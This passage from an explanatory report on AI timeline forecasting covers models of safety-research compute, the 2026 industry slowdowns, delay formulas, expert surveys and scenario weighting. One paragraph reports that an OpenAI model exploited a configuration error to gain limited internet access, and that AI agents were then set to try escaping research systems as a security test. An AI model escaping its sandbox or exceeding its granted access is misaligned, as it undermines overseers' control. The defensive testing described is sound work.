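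By comparison, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The pledge didn't cover compute obtained later, so the pledged amount would be a much smaller share of what OpenAI has now. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Staff numbers are harder to compare because each company decides which work counts as safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had 1,000 capability researchers and moved 150, a given capability would arrive only about a week later, based on the earlier estimate that labour has a weight of about a third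 in research. The delay would be longer if the people who moved were unusually good at choosing experiments.

### Who gives up the compute

Gan uses a model to study where additional safety compute should come from. In the model, a regulator oversees one AI company, which starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the company would need 18 months to get from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI along the way. It also has to limit how much service customers lose, and it can't let any milestone slip by more than 12 months, because a rival might overtake the company.

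Some of the risk comes from each month the company spends at a dangerous level of capability, and some from each step up to a new level. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both. Slowing capability research gives that knowledge more time to grow, but it also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer.

The speed of research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. Compute doubles every six months, so research at a constant share of compute doubles in speed every twelve, before counting the help that better models give. If m is the square root of the new research share divided by the old one, the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI is

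**months needed = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/m)**

The 1.83 is the amount of research that takes 18 months at full speed. Halving the research share makes m about 0.71, so the company finishes after 22.1 months, 4.1 months late. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. If the company raised its safety share from 5% to 10% by taking compute from capability research, it would finish only about 18 days late.

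In the model, taking the compute from customers causes no delay. Gan finds that if customers give up about two months' worth of the service they would normally get over the period, the chance of losing control can fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. These results depend on doing much of the safety work early. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point.

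It is better to take the safety compute from customers now if they can use all the chips that capability research will no longer need once it has finished, because they then lose a lot with each month of delay. Capability research should give up some compute too if customers can't use those chips, or if it takes more than about 64% of compute to begin with. Anthropic's 73% is above that level, which would favour slowing its research, but the true research share could be below it. In the model's two main cases, even the largest sacrifices that Gan tests delay no milestone by more than five and a half months.

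These figures follow from a set of assumptions and aren't estimates of the real danger. The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project example. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see and enforce how the company divides its compute, and that the danger ends once top-expert-dominating AI arrives under human control. The assumption that matters most for dates is that the company buys the same number of chips however much service its customers lose. In practice, lower revenue would eventually mean fewer chips, so taking compute from customers for safety work probably also causes some delay.

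Safety work that also improves capability causes less delay than the formula implies. The regulator could then justify more of it, but only if it knew about the side effect. In Gan's tests, not knowing about the side effect worsened the outcome much more than not knowing how productive safety research was.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, but Amodei called for one in September. He also proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, independent experts with nearly the same access as employees, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

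OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on about 20 September, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed before restarting training on 1 October.

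Also in September, six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks, mainly so that the company can improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered the announcement on 30 November, but Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. Smaller-scale research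 continues, and the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, proposes a law that would require every leading company to wait in this way, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block the use of dangerous models, even inside the company that built them. Hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. These limits would probably have more effect on what happens after human-level AI arrives than on when it arrives.

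Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, he estimates that a superhuman AI researcher would come about two weeks later and top-expert-dominating AI about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he admits is generous. The second milestone probably moves more because AI does more of the research by then, so having to use an older model slows progress more.

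Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company that releases a model six weeks late can lose many customers while barely changing the date of human-level AI.

### The case for slowing down together

Companies and countries that slow down alone risk losing to those that don't. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the example of a company whose leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. They would expect stopping alone to make things worse. An agreement that both companies will stop changes this, because stopping no longer gives the rival the lead.

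Lifland argues that a short slowdown isn't enough. He expects researchers to need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refuses, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing to China.

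Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain that last belief. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since his answer would show whether competition is his real objection. China may be a difficult partner, as it has called the proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

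Enforcement is also a problem because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it start. Anthropic probably did change its schedule, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The 14-day wait is just as hard to check, because it exempts safety and security work and Anthropic decides what that includes.

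Rules about the amount of compute are easier to enforce than rules about its purpose. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that monitoring chips can verify limits on large training runs. Separating safety research from capability research is much harder, which is a good reason to prefer a cap on all research compute. Lifland also favours such a cap, although a regulator would still have to distinguish research from serving customers. Embedded evaluators could help with the harder cases, but thezvi reports that companies promised them full access and haven't provided it.

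### Turning a no-slowdown forecast into an unconditional one

Forecasts that assume no slowdown differ in how strict that assumption is. In August, Lifland and colleagues assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible, which excludes even an 11-day pause, but their November assumption allows for small slowdowns.

Let F(T) be the chance that human-level AI arrives by date T if nobody slows down, q the chance of a slowdown, and d the delay it would cause. With a one-year delay, AI arrives by the end of 2028 only if it would otherwise have arrived by the end of 2027. So

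**P(by T) = (1 − q) × F(T) + q × F(T − d)**

For example, suppose F is 40% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, and there is a 50% chance of a one-year delay. The unconditional chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%.

A forecaster can also allow for several possible delays. Suppose there is a 40% chance of no delay, a 30% chance of a two-month delay, a 20% chance of a one-year delay and a 10% chance of a three-year delay. The chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 is 60% with no delay, 40% with a one-year delay and zero with a three-year delay. With a two-month delay it is 57%, if the 20 percentage points for 2028 are spread evenly over the year. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.3 × 57% + 0.2 × 40%, or 49%.

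A slowdown can't delay human-level AI that has already arrived. If the slowdown starts in the middle of 2028, when F is 50%, then F(T − d) in the formula has to be at least 50%, and the unconditional chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is at least 55%.

The formula also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly. In the illustration, a one-year delay changes the outcome only in the 20% of cases in which AI would otherwise arrive during 2028. If alarming progress made a slowdown 80% likely in those cases, the unconditional chance would be 60% minus 16 points, or 44%.

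### Catching up after a pause

The delay d is usually shorter than the pause that causes it. If a company keeps buying chips while its research is stopped, it restarts with more compute and makes up some of the lost time. The next table uses Gan's research equation to calculate how much. It assumes that research stops completely for twelve months, while compute keeps doubling every six months and is all available afterwards. Dates are in months from the start of the pause.

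| Arrival without the pause | Arrival with the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15.3 months | 9.3 months |
| 12 months | 19.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 18 months | 23.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 36 months | 38.0 months | 2.0 months |

If the pause also stopped compute from growing, every delay would be twelve months. An agreement that covers only training is therefore much weaker than one that also covers chips.

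Suppose the possible slowdown in the earlier illustration is a pause throughout 2027 while companies keep adding chips. By the end of 2028, research would be five months behind instead of twelve. Putting five months into the formula raises the unconditional chance from 50% to about 56%.

Rivals that don't pause can also catch up. If a company with a three-month lead stops for a year and nobody else does, the first human-level AI arrives roughly three months late. So the delay d to the world's first human-level AI can't be much longer than the lead that the pausing developers had over their best rival outside the pause.

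If every American company paused, that developer would probably be Chinese. ChinaTalk puts Chinese models six to seven months behind based on public releases, and estimates that the real gap is about two months longer because American companies keep their best models private for a while. But part of China's speed comes from following the United States, for example by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this. A long pause by the United States alone might therefore delay human-level AI by about seven months to well over a year, because Chinese companies would have less and less to copy.

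Partial slowdowns may shorten the American lead over China by less than one would expect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so giving up half of their compute would shorten the lead by only about three months. Holding back the release of new models might not shorten it at all, because Chinese companies learn from those models and would have to wait for them too.

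This argument fails if China can steal technology it can't copy. Lifland and colleagues think that if a superhuman AI researcher were built in the near future, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, Anthropic's security work during its six-week delay could affect when China gets human-level AI more than the delay affects when America does.

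### Forecasts that defeat themselves

If enough people believe the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, they may cause a pause that stops it from coming true. A believable early forecast therefore raises q in the formula. In the same illustration, suppose the chance of a one-year delay is 10% if people ignore the forecast and 80% if they take it seriously. The chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 is then 58% in the first case and 44% in the second.

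A forecaster who publishes an unconditional probability has to allow for this reaction. Suppose the chance of a one-year delay equals the published probability, p. The true probability is then 60% − 20% × p, which matches the forecast only if p is 50%. Publishing 60% would make the true probability 48%, and publishing 30% would make it 54%.

Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon can also speed up its development. Investors who believe them may pay for more data centres, and governments may decide that they have to build human-level AI before others do. It is unclear whether such forecasts speed AI up more than they slow it down by prompting precautions, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that publishing an early date will delay its arrival.

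The best protection is to publish F, q and d separately. Others can then check whether a slowdown happened and whether it was long enough to explain a miss. The slowdowns described here probably amount to a few weeks at most, so they couldn't explain why a forecast was a year too early.

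## What experts and forecasters say, and how well they have done

Most published dates for human-level AI come from surveys, forecasting platforms or company leaders, and they range from 2026 to 2098. Much of that spread arises because each group is predicting a different event and assuming different conditions. Few forecasters estimate how fast the technology could advance separately from the chance of a slowdown.

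### What a survey answer contains

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it asked when HLMI would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody adopted them. It told researchers to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

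The researchers were asked to assume no major disruption, which clearly rules out a war that destroyed chip factories but may not rule out a government pause on AI research. Their answers are therefore close to a no-slowdown forecast, though some researchers may have allowed for a pause. In 2023 the combined answers put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If, for illustration, there is a 20% chance of a disruption that sets research back 20 years, the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 50% to 42%.

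Each researcher gives three points on a curve. Half name the years in which they think the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others give the chance that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points and averages the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. For example, if three researchers each expect a constant chance per year, and their median dates are 10, 20 and 100 years away, their average curve reaches 50% after 23 years. The median of their three dates is 20 years away, and the mean is 43 years away. Each of these would be a defensible summary of the same answers.

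The form of the question matters even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, researchers asked to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047, 24 years away, combines both groups' answers.

### Four surveys of researchers

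| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed everyone it could find who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It reached 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and got answers from 15%. In 2022 it had invited researchers from only two of the six venues. Researchers from the added venues gave nearly the same HLMI date as the others, so the wider sample doesn't explain the 13-year drop. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and AI made broad progress.

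AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, so they gave the date of 2042 before any of the progress of 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, got answers from 10%, and removed people it had invited by mistake.

Forecasts for individual milestones have shifted less consistently. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found that they expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. But later respondents expected 15 of the 18 tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey to take longer than the 2016 respondents had expected.

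### Why full automation of labour comes so much later

The two questions that produced the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey both told researchers to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues suggest that slow deployment is part of the reason for the gap, but it can't be unless many researchers overlooked that instruction.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, researchers also had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then name a job they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case may well give a later date. The jobs researchers named most often were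 in computing and mathematics, so some may have been thinking of their own jobs.

Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody gave both 2047 and 2116. The dates for a 10% chance are much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. This pattern could arise if a minority doubts that machines will ever do certain jobs. If a third of researchers answered "never", for example, the rest would have to give an average probability of 75% for the combined probability to reach 50%. AI Impacts could learn more by asking the same people both questions in random order.

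Another set of answers is more consistent with the HLMI date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human ability since they started working in it. If each area kept progressing at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. Sixty percent of the researchers said that progress had sped up during their careers, against 17% who said it had slowed, so 19 years may be too long. But machines could reach human level in many separate areas and still be unable to do every task.

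### What researchers think drove past progress

In the surveys, researchers also estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much research effort, funding, work on training data or algorithmic progress. The fifth case was that the cost of computation had fallen only half as far on a logarithmic scale. Grace and colleagues conclude that the researchers thought all five factors had contributed substantially, and falling computing costs the most.

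However, the question about computing costs involved a much larger cut than halving the other inputs, which may be why researchers ranked computing costs first. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, it buys 58 times as much after a decade. Halving that growth on a logarithmic scale leaves a 7.6-fold increase, so computation would end the decade 7.6 times as expensive as it really was.

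"Half as much funding" is ambiguous too, because it could mean half the level or half the growth. By Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, a company with half the staff and half the chips for a decade would finish about seven months behind, having made 6% less progress. If its staff and chips had instead grown half as fast, it would have made about 50% less. Individual answers varied widely, and so many were exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues think some people misunderstood the questions. The answers are good evidence that researchers don't credit any single input with most of the progress, but they are too unclear to use as numbers in a forecast.

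### Dates from other groups

The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of what the public and a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists believe about AI, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. Superforecasters answer the same questions. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that AGI would arrive in 2050 and the median superforecaster predicted 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AGI here means AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

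Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Someone who accepted that figure, and whose median date was 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

Such conditions are easily lost in reporting, as happened with an earlier result from the panel. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) writes that the average expert gives a 23% chance to the panel's scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. In fact, the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. That share can be very different from the scenario's probability. For example, an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario thinks there is no chance that a majority will. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected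 its wording after criticism, according to an update to the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

Forecasters on the platform Metaculus predict when somebody will publicly announce the first general AI system, so a system kept secret wouldn't count. The system has to pass a fixed set of tests, including assembling a model car. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032, so the forecast had moved slightly later during a year of rapid progress.

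Company leaders give the earliest dates. According to Wladawsky-Berger, leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predict that human-level AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029.

| Group | What they are dating | Condition | Median or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
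| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | No such assumption in the 2023 version | 2098 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI is better than top professionals at non-physical jobs | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system to pass a set of tests | Public announcement | October 2032 |
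| Company leaders, 2025 | Human-level AI, variously defined | Usually none stated | 2026–2029 |

Some of the dates in the table are in the opposite order to what the definitions suggest. HLMI should be harder to reach than the panel's AGI, because it includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human labour, yet the researchers' date for it is eight years earlier. The different definitions would make it later, so the gap must come from who answered or how they answered.

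An informal poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it to take three to five years. That puts the median around 2029. But 52% also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expected AGI within five years must have expected the breakthrough by then too. The sample was small, and it isn't clear how Cybernews chose it.

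### How past forecasts turned out

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of about twenty years. AI Impacts' latest two survey medians, 24 and 18 years away, fall in or near the same range. However, the surveys' dates have moved much closer since 2016, whereas the older predictions kept moving later. Critics can also only count a prediction as a failure once its date has passed, so early dates are overrepresented among known failures.

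Recent forecasts are easier to score because many concern measurable quantities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In the table below, FrontierMath is a test of difficult mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
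|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
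| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's two forecasts for the tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

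Researchers did worst on mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem was about 2054. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, although mathematicians may take years to validate the proof. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In Wladawsky-Berger's summary, the most optimistic quarter of the expert panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

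The researchers' date of 2054 was strange even when they gave it, because they expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since an unsolved problem may be too hard for both people and machines. But AI Impacts gives each researcher only some of the questions, so most of them didn't have to consider how their answers fitted together.

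Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully understood how test scores grow. On a steady exponential, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% in one year will later double from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, so a forecast of two more points a year will soon be far too low.

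Almost all of the six misses in the table could therefore come from one mistake about one trend, so they aren't six separate reasons to think forecasters underestimate AI progress. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and 18 months is a short test. If the trend had slowed in 2025, the same people might have overestimated progress.

Forecasters have learned something, but perhaps not enough. When the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its panel on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured for any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon of about 4 hours exceeded all three forecasts. Superforecasters now expect faster progress on METR's tasks than experts do, so they may no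 longer tend to be the group that forecasts the slowest progress.

### From benchmarks to human-level AI

Someone who forecasts benchmarks well has learned how fast test scores rise. To predict when human-level AI will arrive, they also have to know how high the scores must go and what else human-level AI requires.

The panel's experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and they give 2050 as the date for AGI. Its superforecasters give 2028 and 2047. Both groups put AGI about twenty years after eight-hour tasks. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double sixty times in those twenty years, so both groups must expect either much slower growth or obstacles that METR's tasks don't measure, an expectation that no benchmark result has tested yet.

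Suppose three experts expected AGI in 2050, and AI then reaches eight-hour tasks in 2026, four years before the median expert expected. The first might move every forecast four years earlier and now expect AGI in 2046. The second might conclude that all progress is twice as fast as they had assumed, halve the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, and expect AGI in 2038. The third might stay at 2050 because they think AGI depends mainly on abilities the tests don't measure. All three responses would be reasonable, and the experts' past accuracy on benchmarks wouldn't show which was right.

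Benchmark progress did carry over to original work in mathematics. Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original mathematical ideas, but AI crossed it faster than he thought possible. Mathematics is unusually favourable, however, because people can check a proof far more easily than they can judge a business plan. The evidence from ordinary work suggests that benchmark progress has not carried over there. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Their economic forecasts were therefore roughly right, even though they underestimated progress on benchmarks.

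Company leaders' forecasts can be adjusted in the same tentative way. If the events they predict tend to take one to three times as long as they say, then a forecast of human-level AI one to four years after 2025 becomes a forecast of 2026 to 2037. This is at best a rough allowance for optimism, because the correction comes from predictions of events a few months away, and human-level AI is much harder to define than those events.

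### Selection, incentives and copying

People who expect AI to transform the world are probably more likely to work at an AI company or to answer a survey about AI. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents and describing the survey vaguely in its invitations. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts didn't dominate. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who ignored the invitation. The researchers who ran the 2024 survey also think that staff at leading AI companies are underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts recruits. If these insiders know more, underrepresenting them may have made the survey's dates too late.

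*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The surveys covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expect it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

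Staff see models before the public does, which could make them better informed. They also chose to join a company whose leaders expect powerful AI soon, and they hear that view every day. Asking new employees for their forecasts when they arrive and again a year later would help to separate these explanations. Insiders and outsiders also do different jobs, so both could be right about their own work. Background can matter even without any obvious difference in knowledge. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those who took theirs elsewhere.

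Company leaders have the most obvious incentive to predict early dates, which help them attract investors and staff, but Todd found their short-range forecasts fairly accurate. Academics and commentators have incentives too, because their reputations are at stake. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Checking each forecaster's record makes more sense than discounting everyone who has something to gain.

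For the panel's AGI question, AGI counts as having arrived when most panellists agree that it exists, so a member who wants an accurate score has to predict colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. If panellists keep raising their standards, they could take years to agree that AGI exists after the technology meets today's standards.

Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence if the forecasters copy one another. Metaculus forecasters can read the expert surveys, survey respondents can read Metaculus, and nearly everyone who follows the field has seen METR's chart. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand forecasts is only about as good as averaging two independent ones. In the 2023 survey, 44% of the researchers who were asked and answered thought their views on when HLMI would exist didn't differ much from the typical AI researcher's.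 Their actual answers varied enormously, so many of them can't have been copying their colleagues very closely. Copying can also improve a forecast if the forecaster copies someone who knows more.

Grace told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that the dates AI experts give are "a small amount of evidence" and shouldn't be anyone's main guess. The later surveys are much larger, which reduces random error but not the twofold difference in answers between the two ways of asking, or any mistake that most of the researchers share.

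## Combining the estimates into one distribution

After estimating each input separately, a forecaster has to turn those estimates into a probability for each date. The most transparent way is to describe a few different futures, estimate the chance of human-level AI in each, and average the results.

### Weighting scenarios

1. Fix the milestone and use it for every number. A survey date for HLMI and a model's date for the automated coder can't go into the same average.
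2. List scenarios for the inputs that matter most. They mustn't overlap, and together they should cover every case the forecaster can think of.
3. Give each scenario a weight, which is the probability that it will turn out to be the real one.
4. Estimate the chance that the milestone arrives by the chosen date if that scenario is real.
5. Multiply each weight by its conditional probability and add the results.
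6. Keep some weight for models that nobody has written down.

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. "Strong feedback" means that AI's contribution to AI research keeps speeding up progress.

| Scenario | Weight | By end-2028 | By end-2030 | By end-2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback, no slowdown | 0.35 | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Strong feedback, slowdown | 0.20 | 20% | 55% | 85% |
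| Weak feedback, funding sustained | 0.30 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Weak feedback, falling funding | 0.15 | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 28% | 51% | 73% |

For the end of 2030, the calculation is

**0.35 × 85% + 0.20 × 55% + 0.30 × 30% + 0.15 × 10% = 51%**

Repeating this calculation for other years gives the whole distribution. The conditional probabilities come from the methods in earlier sections. For example, the delay formula can convert the 85% probability without a slowdown into the probability with one. Each scenario's probabilities should include any yearly chance of a capability jump, so adding that chance again at the end would count it twice.

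The table has no row for a slowdown with weak feedback because slower progress would alarm fewer people. A forecaster who thinks one could happen anyway has to allow for it in the 30% and 10%.

A forecaster can see which judgement matters most by moving a little weight at a time. Moving 0.10 from strong feedback without a slowdown to weak feedback with falling funding lowers the total for 2030 by 7.5 points, but that change combines several disagreements. Moving 0.10 from the two strong-feedback rows to the two weak ones, in proportion to their weights, lowers the total by 5 points. Making a slowdown 0.10 more likely under strong feedback lowers it by 3, and making falling funding 0.10 more likely under weak feedback lowers it by 2. On these numbers, the strength of the feedback deserves the most time.

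### Models nobody has written down

The weights in the table add up to 1, which leaves no room for a future that fits none of the rows. Suppose the forecaster reserves 10% for such futures and scales the other weights down to match. The four scenarios then contribute 46 points instead of 51. The total would be 46% if human-level AI were impossible in the unlisted futures and 56% if it were certain. A small reserve therefore can't change a middling forecast much, but it matters a lot to a forecast of 1% or 99%.

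*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay about the chance of an AI catastrophe rather than about dates, distinguishes parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about a model's numbers, from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the model itself. Trying more numbers only addresses parameter uncertainty. The reserve is a crude allowance for structural uncertainty.

It is hard to know how large the reserve should be, because nobody has a track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main gaps in their April 2026 review of forecasting methods. They say the field also lacks benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming, a continuous view of what current AI systems can do, and independent checks of its most influential forecasting models. Nobody, they note, has systematically replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model or tested it for flaws.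 They want organisations independent of the AI companies to challenge the models' core assumptions, publish how much the results depend on each input, and compare predictions with outcomes, as already happens in climate modelling and macroeconomics.

They also recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, because the field relies on a narrow set of methods. This seems the best way to find the missing models, since people with the same training will probably leave out the same scenarios. The review isn't systematic, and much of the literature it covers is blog posts and forum discussions, so it may also miss what people outside that community would have said.

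### Simulating thousands of futures

A simulation replaces the four scenarios with thousands, because four can't represent inputs that vary continuously, such as the growth rate of compute. The forecaster gives each input a range of possible values. For each scenario, a computer picks one value for every input and calculates the arrival date. The share of scenarios in which human-level AI arrives by the end of 2030 is the forecast probability of arrival by then.

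Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster starts from the beginning of 2027 and uses a simple model:

**months until arrival = doublings still needed × months per doubling**

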